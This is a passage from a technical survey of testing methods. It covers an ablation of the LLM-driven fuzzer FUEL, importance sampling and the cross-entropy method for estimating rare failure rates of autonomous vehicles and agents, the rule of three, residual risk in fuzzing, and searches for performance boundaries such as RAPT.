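TitanFuzz covered the most code but found no new bugs. On TensorFlow, too, it covered 6% more lines than FUEL but found none, while FUEL found two. TitanFuzz tests one operation at a time, and Yang and colleagues argue that many of the remaining bugs appear only when several operations interact. A line counts as covered once it has run, regardless of what ran before it, so line coverage misses these interactions. Neuron coverage has a similar limitation. TitanFuzz is also the older tool, so developers may have already fixed the bugs it is good at finding.

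Yang and colleagues then removed parts of FUEL one at a time and ran 1,000 tests on PyTorch with each version:

| Version of FUEL | New bugs | Lines covered |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 6 | 96,405 |
| Raw results in place of the written analysis | 1 | 92,009 |
| No suggested operations | 2 | 88,201 |
| No feedback from bugs | 2 | 95,398 |
| No feedback from coverage | 5 | 90,540 |
| No feedback from error messages | 4 | 95,807 |

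Removing the coverage feedback reduced the lines covered by 6% and the bugs found from six to five. Removing the bug feedback reduced the lines covered by only 1%, but the bugs found fell to two. These bug counts are small and seem to come from single runs, so the difference between six and five isn't meaningful, and even the difference between six and two could be partly luck. Still, the pattern makes sense because bugs tend to occur near other bugs, so a description of the last bug is a better guide to the next than a list of the lines that ran.

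The written analysis also seems to matter a great deal, but its value depends on the language models. With DeepSeek-V3 as the analyst and Qwen-2.5-Coder as the writer, FUEL ran 1,000 tests for $1.68 and found six bugs, or $0.28 per bug. With a smaller free model in place of DeepSeek-V3, it found only two. With GPT-5 as the analyst and Claude Sonnet 4 as the writer, it found eight bugs for $9.63, or about $1.20 per bug. All of these are cheap compared with a programmer's time, so speed will limit most testers more than cost. FUEL needs about 24 seconds per test, and NeuRI runs more than 170 tests in that time.

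## Estimating failure rates from tests aimed at failure, since 2016

FUEL found eight new bugs in 3,587 tests of PyTorch, but this ratio doesn't measure how often PyTorch fails in ordinary use, because FUEL generated programs that seemed likely to break it. Every adaptive search has this problem, including the halving search in the braking example.

A tester can avoid the problem by drawing scenarios as often as they occur in traffic, but a good system fails so rarely that this takes an enormous number of runs. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (Zhao, Lam and colleagues, 2016) calculates from US statistics for 2013 that one fatal crash occurred for every 99 million miles driven. At the average yearly mileage, one driver would take 6,877 years to cover that distance. *Rare-event simulation* is a set of statistical methods that make the rare event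 common in the simulator and then correct the estimated rate to account for the change.

### Weighting each failure

Suppose traffic produces scenario $x$ with probability $p(x)$ and the test generator produces it with probability $q(x)$. Let $F(x)$ be 1 if the system fails in that scenario and 0 if it passes. The failure rate in traffic is

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \sum_x p(x)\,F(x) = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,F(x)$$

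The second sum only multiplies and divides by $q(x)$, but it turns the failure rate into an average over the generator's tests. A tester can therefore estimate it from $n$ of those tests:

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\,F(x_i), \qquad w(x) = \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

Here $w(x)$ is the importance weight. If the generator produces a failure 5,000 times as often as it occurs in traffic, each occurrence counts as 1/5,000 of a failure.

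Suppose a system always fails in one dangerous region and never elsewhere, and the region has a probability of 0.0001 in normal use. If a generator puts half its tests there, about 50 of 100 runs fail, so the raw failure rate is about 50%. Weighting each failure by 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002 gives an estimate of 50 × 0.0002/100 = 0.0001, which is the true rate.

The number of failures in 100 runs has a standard deviation of 5, so the estimate has a relative standard error of 10%. With ordinary sampling, the relative standard error after $n$ runs is $\sqrt{(1 - P_{\text{fail}})/(n P_{\text{fail}})}$, and reaching 10% takes about a million runs.

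A generator that put all its tests in the region would do better still. Every run would fail and have a weight of 0.0001, so one run would give the exact failure rate. Zhao and colleagues point out that nobody can build this generator directly, because calculating its weights requires the failure rate the tester is trying to find. It is still a useful target, and the methods below are attempts to approximate it.

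### Failures that the generator misses

The correction works only if the generator can produce every scenario that leads to a failure. Suppose the system also fails in a second region, which has a probability of 0.0003 in normal use, so that the true failure rate is 0.0004. If the generator never samples that region, the estimate stays near 0.0001, a quarter of the true value, even though its relative standard error after 10,000 runs is only 1%.

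If a generator visits the second region once in 1,000 runs, its estimate is correct on average but unstable. Each visit has a weight of 0.3. In 100 runs there is a 90% chance of no visit, which leaves the estimate near 0.0001. A single visit adds 0.003, which makes the estimate about eight times too high. A relative standard error of 10% takes about 56,000 runs instead of 100. If the generator visits the region only once in 100,000 runs, the same precision takes 5.6 million runs, far more than the 250,000 that ordinary sampling needs.

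The standard error gives little warning of this, because the tester calculates it from the same runs, which contain no sign of the second region until one of them reaches it. A narrow margin of error is therefore weak evidence that the estimate is accurate, unless the tester has another reason to think the generator covers all the failures.

### Improving the generator with the cross-entropy method

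Testers rarely know in advance where the dangerous regions are, so the *cross-entropy method* learns them from earlier runs. It starts with a family of distributions defined by a few numbers, such as bell curves with different averages, and repeatedly adjusts those numbers to bring the generator closer to the ideal one. Closer means a smaller Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another.

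Suppose a single number $x$ describes how dangerously another car cuts in. In traffic, $x$ follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1, so large values are rare, and the car under test crashes whenever $x$ is above 7. That happens in about 1 cut-in in 1,100. For an exponential distribution, the method's update is simple. The new average is the weighted average of $x$ over the runs that failed:

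$$\text{new average} = \frac{\sum_i w(x_i)\,F(x_i)\,x_i}{\sum_i w(x_i)\,F(x_i)}$$

The first 1,000 runs would contain about one crash, which is too few to learn from. A common solution is to treat the worst tenth of the runs as failures at first. These runs have $x$ above about 2.3, with an average of 3.3. The generator draws the next 1,000 cut-ins with that average, and 12% of them end in a crash, so the method can use real crashes from here on. The weighted average of $x$ in these crashes is 8, and when the generator draws with this average, 42% of runs end in a crash. Further rounds leave this average unchanged. Estimating the crash rate with a relative standard error of 10% then takes about 920 runs, compared with about 110,000 by ordinary sampling.

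The weights matter in the update as well as in the final estimate. Without them, the average would rise by 7 every round, because the crashes in each round are more extreme than those in the round before. The generator would eventually produce cut-ins so violent that they almost never happen, and too few of those just above 7 that cause most real crashes.

### Cut-ins on Michigan roads

Zhao and colleagues used the method to test a simulated car with adaptive cruise control and automatic emergency braking. They modelled the braking on tests of a 2011 Volvo V60. To find out how people change lanes, they took 403,581 lane changes recorded by cars in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and kept the roughly 174,000 in which the gap was closing. They described each by the other vehicle's speed, the gap, and the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed). They ran the cross-entropy method for ten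 rounds, with 500 simulated lane changes per round when looking for crashes.

When the event was a conflict, meaning that the vehicles got too close, the method mainly shortened the gaps. For crashes, it mainly shortened the time to collision, because the emergency brake responds to that.

Zhao and colleagues found their method to be about 2,000 to 20,000 times faster than natural driving, mostly because it leaves out the driving between lane changes. To estimate the conflict rate to within 20% with 80% confidence, ordinary sampling needed 5,900 simulated lane changes and the weighted method needed 364, a factor of 16. But they counted 7.64 miles of driving for each natural lane change and only the few seconds of the manoeuvre for each accelerated one, which multiplies the 16 by about 170 to give 2,770. If simulated lane changes cover the same distance in the crash tests, removing this effect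 reduces the factor for crashes from 11,700 to about 70. Importance weights and the cross-entropy method account for this remaining saving, which is still large.

### A whole driving system, and 500 variables

A cut-in takes only three numbers to describe. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) tried the method on a far larger problem in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*. They simulated six vehicles on about 2 km of Interstate 80 in California, with the software under test driving one of them. They trained neural networks on videos of real traffic from that road to make the other five drive like people. The generator could change the vehicles' starting positions and their speeds. It could also change 404 of the numbers inside the network that drove the other five, which made some of them more aggressive.

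With so many variables, importance weights become hard to control. The weight of a scenario is the product of one ratio for each independent variable. With 500 ratios, the weight is about 20,000 if each is 1.02 and about 0.00004 if each is 0.98. O'Kelly and colleagues kept the weights manageable by capping the generator's change to the average of each network number at 0.01. This also kept the driving fairly realistic, but it limited how far the generator could move towards dangerous scenarios.

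The feedback signal was the shortest time to collision in each run, and the generator learned from the worst 1%. It learned to box in the car under test and to make the vehicles behind it 20% faster. It produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as ordinary sampling. The team compared the resulting estimates for software that steered by laser measurements, without a camera. These are the estimated numbers of dangerous events per 100,000 runs, with their standard errors:

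| Time to collision below | Ordinary sampling, 1.3 million runs | Ordinary sampling, 100,000 runs | Cross-entropy, 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 s | 1.24 ± 0.31 | 2.0 ± 1.4 | 1.98 ± 0.89 |
| 0.15 s | 8.1 ± 0.8 | 10.0 ± 3.2 | 6.6 ± 1.5 |
| 0.19 s | 133 ± 3 | 132 ± 12 | 108 ± 10 |
| 0.20 s | 186 ± 4 | 185 ± 14 | 164 ± 14 |

The cross-entropy method reduced the standard error from 1.4 to 0.89 for the rarest events and made no difference for the most common ones. These figures leave out the runs used to train the generator, which took 100 rounds of 5,000 runs. If the tester had used all 600,000 runs for ordinary sampling, the standard error in the first row would have been about 0.46, roughly half that of the cross-entropy method. The training is therefore worthwhile only if it is much shorter or if the tester reuses the generator.

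The weighted estimates also tend to be low. In three of the four rows, the weighted estimate is below the one from 1.3 million ordinary runs, and in the third row the difference is about 2.5 standard errors. The team then tested software that steered by camera, with a shorter training of 20 rounds of 1,000 runs, and all four weighted estimates were 33% to 56% below those from ordinary sampling. O'Kelly and colleagues regard their estimates as better calibrated. The differences could be due to chance, since the rows share many of the same events, but a generator that rarely produces some kinds of failure would also tend to give low estimates.

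O'Kelly and colleagues prefer this approach to rules about who is to blame for a crash, like those some users of adaptive stress testing added to their rewards. They argue that no set of rules can cover every case, and that the probability of a crash is a better guide to whether it matters. They accept, however, that the estimated rate is meaningful only if the traffic model is accurate, although the method can still find dangerous scenarios if it isn't.

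### Learning from weaker versions of the system

The cross-entropy method needs a score that identifies near misses. If each run gives only a pass or a fail and almost all of them pass, the method can't pick out the worst tenth of runs to learn from. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) had this problem in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* with a simulated humanoid that a neural network had learned to keep upright. After 300,000 training runs, the humanoid fell about once in 110,000 runs. Finding out where it fell by running it repeatedly would have taken far more runs than the training had.

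The controller had fallen often while it was still learning. A second network, trained on those earlier runs, predicts the probability $f(x)$ that the controller fails from starting position $x$, given how far training had progressed. The predictor doesn't need to get the overall failure rate right, because if it overestimates every probability by a factor of ten, it still ranks the starting positions correctly and the importance weights cancel the error.

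To find a failure, the tester draws many starting positions at random, runs the one with the highest predicted probability of failure, and repeats this until something fails. The team did this for five controllers on each of two tasks, standing and driving a simulated car around a track. The median results were:

| Task | Runs to a failure, random | Runs to a failure, with predictor | Runs to estimate the rate, random | Runs to estimate the rate, with predictor |
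|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 11,000 | 750 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 510,000 | 15,000 |

The last two columns show how many runs were needed for the estimate to be within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time. These figures come from a separate experiment and are not medians over five controllers. The predictor made finding a fall by the humanoid more than 3,000 times faster, but it made estimating how often the humanoid falls only 34 times faster. The speedup is smaller because an estimate has to cover all starting positions, while a search can return to the worst known one.

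When the tester estimates the failure rate, the generator should choose each starting position in proportion to $p(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$. The square root comes from minimizing the variance of the weighted estimate, which depends on the sum of $p(x)^2 f(x)/q(x)$. If two positions are equally common in normal use, and the humanoid always falls from one but only 1 time in 100 from the other, the generator should choose the first 10 times as often, not 100 times. To sample this way, the tester draws a position from the normal-use distribution $p(x)$, keeps it with probability $\sqrt{f(x)}$, and otherwise draws again. Redrawing adds little computation because drawing a position takes almost none compared with running the simulation.

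A simpler method is to rerun the starting positions from which the system failed during training. For the humanoid, this took a median of about 10,000 runs to find a fall, far fewer than random testing. But one of the five controllers had learned to handle every position from which it fell during training, and still fell from others.

The predictor can also miss failures that occur in the finished system but not in its earlier versions. Uesato and colleagues argue that their estimates would have varied wildly if the generator had neglected any important failures. Their stronger evidence is a check of the estimates against 20 million ordinary runs for the humanoid and 5 million for the car. Someone who needed this method in practice wouldn't have those runs, and if the generator never reached a failure, the estimates would be steady but too low. The team suggests running ordinary sampling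 alongside the weighted method and using the ordinary estimate if that sampling finds several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing, but it protects only against failures common enough for ordinary sampling to find.

The estimates also help in choosing between systems. The team compared 50 versions of the humanoid's controller from different stages of training. With ordinary sampling, 36 of them never fell, so the team could not choose among them. With the weighted method, the team identified a version more than three times as reliable as the one chosen with ordinary sampling.

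### Training the surrounding traffic

Starting positions are fixed before a run begins, but other drivers keep making decisions throughout it. A drive through traffic may involve thousands of these decisions, and if the generator changes them all, the weights become as unmanageable as in the 500-variable case. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, avoid this by changing very few decisions. The surrounding vehicles nearly always behave as the traffic model predicts, but occasionally one makes a dangerous manoeuvre. They justify this with US crash records, in which 91.5% of deaths in 2018 occurred in crashes involving only one or two vehicles.

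The weight of a drive is a product over its time steps:

$$W = \prod_{k} \frac{p(u_k \mid s_k)}{q(u_k \mid s_k)}$$

Here $u_k$ is what the surrounding vehicles do at step $k$ and $s_k$ is the traffic situation then. The ratio is 1 whenever the generator leaves the probabilities of the vehicles' actions unchanged. Suppose a car alongside would cut in with a probability of 0.0001 at some moment and the generator raises this to 0.5. If the car cuts in, the drive's weight is multiplied by 0.0002. If it doesn't, the weight is multiplied by about 2, because the generator has roughly halved the probability of the car not cutting in. A drive that crashes after two such moments without a cut-in and a third with one would have a weight of about 2 × 2 × 0.0002 = 0.0008.

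The team used reinforcement learning and stand-in models of the car under test to learn how dangerous each manoeuvre would be. They tested two simulated self-driving cars, one built from standard models of driver behaviour and one trained by reinforcement learning. They report that the method needed several orders of magnitude less testing than would be needed in natural traffic.

Two years later, in the *Nature* paper *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues used a neural network instead of hand-written rules to decide when to intervene. At each moment, a separate danger measure determines the most critical nearby vehicle and a manoeuvre for it. The network outputs the probability of that manoeuvre, between 0.001 and 0.999.

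The network learns from a reward at the end of each drive. The reward is zero if there is no crash and $-W_\pi W_b$ if there is one, where $W_\pi$ is the weight the drive would have under the network being trained and $W_b$ is its weight under the policy that produced the training drives. On average, the reward equals the negative of the part of the estimate's variance that the network can change. Maximizing the reward therefore makes the estimate as precise as possible, without anyone having to define a good test.

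Because a crash can only lower the reward, a network that learned from its own drives could raise its reward by avoiding crashes that are hard to estimate. Those crashes would then disappear from the training data and later from the estimate. When the team trained a network this way, the estimated crash rate was too low. They solved the problem by collecting all the training drives with a fixed policy that makes the dangerous manoeuvre 1% of the time. Crashes that the network would rarely produce still occur in these drives, and their large weights under the network reduce its reward heavily.

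Another difficulty is that almost nothing in ordinary traffic leads to a crash, so the network has very little to learn from. The "dense" in the title refers to the solution, which is to delete every moment at which no manoeuvre could noticeably change the probability of a crash and join the remaining moments together. In a preliminary experiment where the network was trained only to cause crashes, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. The reinforcement learning algorithm learned nothing from the full data, but it learned to cause crashes when trained on the reduced data.

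### How much faster, and in which traffic

The basic test was a 400 m drive on a simulated two-lane highway. The raw crash rate among the generated tests was 0.00321 per drive, about 20,000 times the rate of 0.000000158 in the simulated natural traffic. After weighting, the two rates agreed. Estimating the crash rate to within 30% with 90% confidence took 190 million natural drives but 91,000 generated ones on average, 2,100 times fewer. The speed-up is smaller than the increase in crashes because the weights are uneven. If every crash had the same weight, about 9,400 drives would have been enough. On 25 km drives the method was 940 times faster, and at a simulated German roundabout it was 2,370 times faster.

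These counts exclude the training, which ran on 500 processor cores. One training run can serve several systems, though, because the same generator also sped up the testing of a second driving model by a factor of about 1,000 without retraining. To check accuracy, the team simulated 234 million natural drives for comparison, but at the natural crash rate these contain only about 37 crashes. That is enough to rule out a large error in the overall crash rate, but not to show that the generator finds every rare type of crash.

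Feng and colleagues also tested a real car, a Lincoln MKZ running the open-source driving software Autoware. It drove on two empty test tracks in Michigan while a computer simulated the traffic around it. The estimates reached the same 30% precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other. With natural traffic, this would have taken more than 20 million tests on each track. The paper's largest claimed speed-up, about 100,000 times, comes from this comparison. The car received the positions of the simulated vehicles by radio, so the tests covered its planning and control but not its detection of other vehicles.

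The track results also depend on a simpler traffic model. The team expected to need about 10,000 laps with the full model, too many for a university group, so they switched to randomized versions of two standard models of how drivers follow other cars and change lanes. In the 2021 study, several of the same researchers had found that one of these, the Intelligent Driver Model, produced unnatural speeds and gaps, partly because it was not random enough. Randomizing the model addresses that problem to some extent, but the crash rates from the tracks apply only to this simplified traffic and are not estimates for Michigan's roads.

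Even with the full model, Feng and colleagues' estimate is unbiased only in the sense that on average it equals the crash rate in their simulated natural traffic. If real drivers cut in five times as often as the model assumes, every crash that starts with a cut-in gets a weight five times too small, and running more tests won't reveal the error. The 2021 model was based on daytime highway driving on dry roads in Michigan. It reproduced the recorded speeds and gaps well, but that doesn't show that it reproduces the rare, reckless manoeuvres that the estimate depends on most. It also assumed that all drivers choose their manoeuvres independently.

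### Updating the predictor during the test

The generators described so far learn before the main test begins, often from a stand-in for the system. If the real system fails in different scenarios from the stand-in, a library prepared this way will contain the wrong ones. In *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) update a failure predictor while the test is running. They first train this neural network on the stand-in's results, using equal numbers of failures and passes because failures there can be rarer than one in a million. They then pause the test at regular intervals to retrain it on the real system's results, keeping each retraining short so that the network does not forget what it learned earlier.

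The generator draws a fixed share $\epsilon$ of its tests from normal use. It draws the rest from the scenarios whose predicted probability of failure is above a threshold. No failure region is shut out, however wrong the predictor is, and no importance weight can exceed $1/\epsilon$. (If the tester uses the results to estimate a failure rate, each test needs the weight from the version of the generator that produced it.)

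Yang and colleagues say that this guarantees 100% coverage of the failure states, which is true only in the long run. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.1 and the predictor overlooks the region from the earlier example, which has a probability of 0.0003. The generator then reaches that region about once in 33,000 tests. A tester would need about 100,000 tests for a 95% chance of reaching it at least once, ten times as many as with ordinary sampling. A larger $\epsilon$ protects better against the predictor's mistakes but leaves fewer tests for the regions that it gets right.

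### When no test fails

Suppose a tester runs $n$ tests and none fails. If the tests are independent and drawn from normal use, the probability of this result is $(1 - p)^n$, where $p$ is the failure rate. This probability falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below $3/n$. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 3,000 tests without a failure, for example, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000.

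By this rule, a test record without failures proves little about rare failures. If the average is one fatal crash per 99 million miles, a car would have to drive about 297 million miles without one to show that it is no worse than average. Uesato and colleagues' humanoid falls once in 110,000 runs, so it would have had a 6.5% chance of getting through 300,000 runs without a fall.

Adaptive tests don't satisfy the assumptions of the rule of three. In the braking example, suppose the engineers repair the fault below 23.4 m. The tester then runs 10,000 adaptive tests, all closer than 32 m because every earlier collision was in that range, and the car passes them all. The rule would put the failure rate below 0.03%, but the car still fails between 50 and 52 m, a range that accounts for 3% of encounters. Importance weights don't help either, because with no failures to weight, the estimate and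 its standard error are both zero.

When a generator draws a fixed share of its tests from normal use, the tester can apply the rule of three to those tests alone. If 1,000 of 10,000 tests came from normal use and all 1,000 passed, the failure rate is probably below 0.3%. The other 9,000 don't tighten this bound, however well chosen they were. They may still give an engineer good reason for confidence, but quantifying that confidence requires assumptions about how well the generator searches.

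Marcel Böhme has worked on estimating the *residual risk* in fuzzing, the probability that the next input would expose a bug when none has so far. *STADS* (2018) compares a fuzzer to an ecologist counting species, with branches of code as the species. Ecologists can estimate the chance that the next observation is a new species from the number of species seen exactly once. If a million random inputs have reached 20 branches exactly once each, the chance that the next input reaches something new is about 20 in a million, or 1 in 50,000. The chance of exposing an undiscovered bug is no higher than that, because such a bug would also count as something new.

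The ordinary estimates of residual risk work for a fuzzer that ignores its earlier results. A fuzzer like AFL builds on the files it has stored and gets better at reaching new code, so its earlier runs are a poor guide to the next one. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that the ordinary estimates are much too low for such fuzzers. An engineer who relies on them might stop a campaign that would need to run many times longer to reach the intended level of risk. The researchers proposed new estimators that allow for the fuzzer's improvement.

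Even a correct estimate from fuzzing applies only to the fuzzer's inputs, many of which are malformed files that ordinary users would never open. Converting it into a failure rate in ordinary use would require importance weights, which depend on how often people open each possible file, and nobody has a reliable model of that. For security bugs, the rate in ordinary use matters less because an attacker can choose a file that causes the failure.

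## Mapping the boundary between success and failure, since 2017

A failure rate measures how often a system fails, but not under which conditions. A single failure shows only one set of conditions, and the worst failure is often the least useful. In the braking example, the worst failure is a pedestrian stepping out right in front of the bumper, which no car could avoid. An engineer learns more from two less extreme runs, one at 23 m, where the car hits the pedestrian, and one at 24 m, where it stops. These runs locate the threshold to within a metre, and because almost nothing else differs between them, little else could explain the change in outcome.

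A *performance boundary* is where a small change in the scenario turns one kind of outcome into another. Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive generation of challenging scenarios for testing and evaluation of autonomous vehicles*, describe a search for such boundaries, which they first published in 2017. It returns *boundary pairs*, which are two similar scenarios on opposite sides of a boundary. (GenBo, the driving tool mentioned earlier, also looks for such pairs, in order to retrain the software on them.)

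In *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems*, Mullins (2018) gives several reasons for testing near the boundary between success and failure. Where a system almost always passes or almost always fails, another test adds little. Tests under the worst conditions can miss failures that occur in milder ones. Outcomes near a boundary are also the most sensitive to software changes, so pairs of scenarios on either side of it can show whether a new version behaves differently. However, these pairs don't show whether their scenarios are common in real use, so an engineer still has to judge which boundaries matter.

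### Predicting tests that nobody has run

To find a boundary, a search has to predict the outcomes of tests it hasn't run, which is the job of a surrogate model. A *Gaussian process* is a surrogate that gives two numbers for each untested scenario: a predicted score and an uncertainty. It assumes that similar scenarios have similar scores, and a function $k$, the kernel, specifies how quickly the similarity fades with distance. Suppose the tester has run the scenarios $X$ and recorded the scores $Y$, and $K$ is the table of kernel values for every pair of those scenarios. For a new scenario $\theta$, the prediction $\mu$ and uncertainty $\sigma$ are

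$$\mu(\theta) = k(\theta,X)^\top (K+\varepsilon^2 I)^{-1} Y$$

$$\sigma^2(\theta) = k(\theta,\theta) - k(\theta,X)^\top (K+\varepsilon^2 I)^{-1} k(\theta,X)$$

where $\varepsilon$ allows for noise in the scores. The prediction is a weighted sum of the earlier scores. The uncertainty is small next to a test already run and grows with distance from it.

A rule then turns the two numbers into the next test. *Bayesian optimization* is the general name for this approach, and its usual aim is to find the highest or lowest score in few tests. To map a boundary, a tester needs a different rule. One from 2005, named Straddle, picks the scenario with the highest value of

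$$h(\theta) = \beta\,\sigma(\theta) - |\mu(\theta) - \gamma|$$

Here $\gamma$ is the score that separates a pass from a fail. The first term favours places where the model's predictions are uncertain, and the second favours places where the predicted score is close to $\gamma$. The weight $\beta$ sets the balance between them.

Suppose the tester has run the car at 16 m and 32 m. The score is the gap left when the car stops or, after a collision, minus the extra distance it would have needed. The two scores are −7.4 and 8.6, and $\gamma$ is 0. With $\beta = 0.5$ and a kernel of $400\,e^{-(\text{difference in metres})^2/200}$, the candidates look like this:

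| Pedestrian steps out at | Predicted score | Uncertainty | $h$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | −2.9 | 19.2 | 6.7 |
| 24 m | 0.7 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| 40 m | 7.8 | 13.4 | −1.1 |
| 64 m | 0.1 | 20.0 | 9.9 |

The search tests 64 m next, because the model's prediction there is very uncertain. It then tests 0 m, and its fifth test is at about 22 m, close to the true threshold of 23.4 m.

This search misses the pocket of failures between 50 and 52 m because it assumes that scores change smoothly, which is also what makes the method efficient. After five tests, the model predicts a probability of about 87% that the car will stop at 51 m, and $h$ there is about −11. At the model's predicted boundary, $h$ can never be negative, so the search keeps returning to the main threshold instead of testing 51 m.

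### Disagreement among neighbours

Mullins and others at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory built the Range Adversarial Planning Tool (RAPT) for naval test ranges. They tried a Gaussian process, but its computing time grows with the cube of the number of tests. For large searches, RAPT instead uses only the tests nearest to each candidate.

An engineer first chooses which parts of a mission to vary and how to score the result. RAPT runs a batch of random scenarios. It then draws many random candidates, gives each a score, runs the highest-scoring ones as the next batch, and repeats this until the budget runs out. When outcomes fall into categories, such as pass and fail, a candidate's score is

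$$M(x) = u(x)^g \, d(x)^v$$

where $u$ is the share of pairs among its nearest neighbours that had different outcomes, and $d$ is its average distance from those neighbours. The exponents $g$ and $v$ adjust the balance between disagreement and distance. With both set to 1 and four neighbours, the scores are:

| Neighbours' outcomes | Average distance | $u$ | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 passes, 2 failures | 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.067 |
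| 3 passes, 1 failure | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.050 |
| 3 passes, 1 failure | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.100 |
| 4 passes | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 passes | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Four neighbours make six pairs. With two passes and two failures, four of the six pairs disagree, which gives 0.67. With four passes, no pair disagrees, so multiplying by the distance gives zero, however large it is. The formula alone therefore gives an unexplored area a score of zero if the tests around it all had the same outcome. For example, if the car has stopped at 40, 44, 56 and 60 m, a candidate at 51 m scores zero. RAPT can still test such an area by chance, in its random first batch or when it fills a batch with candidates that score zero. For the field trials described below, the team also set aside 30,000 of 150,000 simulations for a global search.

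Parameters that don't affect the outcome can make similar scenarios look far apart. RAPT estimates each parameter's importance by fitting a decision tree to the results, then shrinks distances along the unimportant ones. Adding up to ten irrelevant inputs to an artificial function reduced the share of tests that landed near a boundary by about 15% with this correction and about 90% without it.

Once the runs are finished, RAPT groups them by outcome and divides each group into connected regions. It then looks for pairs of scenarios with different outcomes that are each other's nearest neighbours across the boundary. It keeps a pair if the two scenarios are closer than a set distance.

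### A million simulated missions

Mullins tested RAPT on a simulated underwater vehicle. The vehicle had to visit three survey areas in a set order, surface in a transmission area during a time window, stay out of a forbidden area, avoid obstacles and return home. The search varied 18 parameters, including the start time (which determined the tide), the time window and the positions of the obstacles. Each outcome fell into one of four categories, depending on whether the vehicle met its mission goals and whether it obeyed the safety rules. The team gave the vehicle flawed decision-making so that all four would occur reasonably often.

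In one pair of scenarios, the vehicle fails to find a way past some barriers and leaves to transmit its data. With the longer time window, it stays safe but wastes too much fuel at the barriers to complete the mission. With a slightly shorter window, it leaves earlier and has enough fuel to complete the mission, but it gets trapped on the way home and has to cross the forbidden area to reach the recovery point. An engineer would find it hard to guess from either run alone that a small change to the deadline could have this effect.

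The team submitted a million runs for RAPT and another million spread evenly over the 18 parameters. Of these, 883,000 and 850,000 respectively were valid. RAPT's samples were on average only about 10% closer to a boundary than the evenly spread ones, but RAPT did better at finding rare boundaries. The most common boundary type made up 20% less of its boundary samples, and the other types all grew by at least half.

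The 10% is worth more than it seems, because extra runs reduce the spacing between tests very slowly when there are many parameters. To bring evenly spread tests 10% closer together in 18 dimensions, a tester needs about $(1/0.9)^{18} = 6.7$ times as many, or 1.9 times as many if only six of the parameters matter. But nobody knows this system's true boundaries, so the study can't show how many either method missed.

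The gains were larger on artificial functions with known boundaries. With three inputs, 12.2% of RAPT's first 3,000 tests landed near a boundary, compared with 3.5% of evenly spread tests. RAPT needed 12,100 tests to converge, and the even spread needed 26,200. These tests used the version of RAPT without the correction for unimportant parameters. With two inputs, the reported shares after 1,000 tests are 19.2% and 6.4%, but these figures are less reliable. The dissertation reports almost identical results on two quite different functions for three of the four methods it compares, so at least one set is probably a copying error.

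Random errors in the results weaken the method. Mullins changed a fixed share of the outcomes on one artificial function to a wrong category. RAPT's advantage shrank sharply as this share rose from zero to 10%, though RAPT stayed ahead of evenly spread tests. A single wrong result differs from its neighbours even where there is no boundary, so the search runs tests there.

Pass/fail results can also be too coarse. In one simulated scenario, small errors in the vehicle's estimate of its position determined whether it judged that it had enough fuel to continue or turned back. The team wanted to find such changes, but the mission success rate varied less there than in other, less interesting places. Mullins therefore added a way to extract boundaries after the runs for any of 66 detailed measurements, such as the closest distance to a waypoint. For about 860,000 runs, this took about 20 seconds,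 compared with about two hours for the earlier method.

### Five pairs in the water

In November 2017, the team ran RAPT's scenarios at the US Navy's test range at Keyport, using an Iver2 vehicle about 1.5 m long. The team could not put large obstacles in the water, so the forbidden areas existed only in software and the vehicle detected them with a simulated sonar. The team could make only 24 runs, and selected five boundary pairs from about 120,000 simulated scenarios.

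Before the trials, they ran about 2,000 slightly altered versions of each selected scenario in the simulator. Most of the scenarios turned out to be much closer to a boundary than the first search had indicated, and some were close to boundaries that it had missed. The results in the water were:

| Pair | Difference the team wanted to see | What happened in the water |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enters a forbidden area near a waypoint, or doesn't | As simulated |
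| 2 | Gives up a waypoint, or tries to reach it | Difference appeared, but the vehicle then took another route |
| 3 | Completes the survey, or leaves early to transmit | No difference until the team changed the time windows |
| 4 | Resumes the survey after transmitting, or goes home | No difference until the team cut the starting battery level, and then the vehicle went home too early |
| 5 | Transmits first and finishes, or runs short of fuel | As simulated, in a single run of the pair because of bad weather |

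The simulator's tide data had almost no relation to the real currents. The vehicle's speed also differed from its simulated speed, although the dissertation says in one place that it was faster and in others slower. Together, these errors made the vehicle behave as if it had more battery and later deadlines, which shifted all the boundaries in a similar way.

Mullins concludes that the team predicted every behaviour seen in the water, either in the first search or in the altered versions. This is a generous standard, because the altered versions produced several possible behaviours for some pairs, and any of them would have counted. By a stricter standard, three of the five pairs showed the intended difference without changes by hand. The trials also reveal a drawback of choosing very close pairs. The closest pair is best in a simulator because it leaves the fewest possible causes for the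 difference, but if the simulator is slightly wrong, both members of a very close pair can fall on the same side of the boundary in the water.

### Pass, fail and unknown

RAPT gives an engineer examples from the boundary. An engineer who has to state where a vehicle is safe needs a verdict on every scenario, including those nobody has run. Tu, Suo and colleagues, in *Towards Scalable Coverage-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, built a tool for this in 2023, named GUARD. It fits a Gaussian process to a safety score, such as the smallest distance between the vehicle and anything else, and calculates the probability that a scenario meets the requirement:

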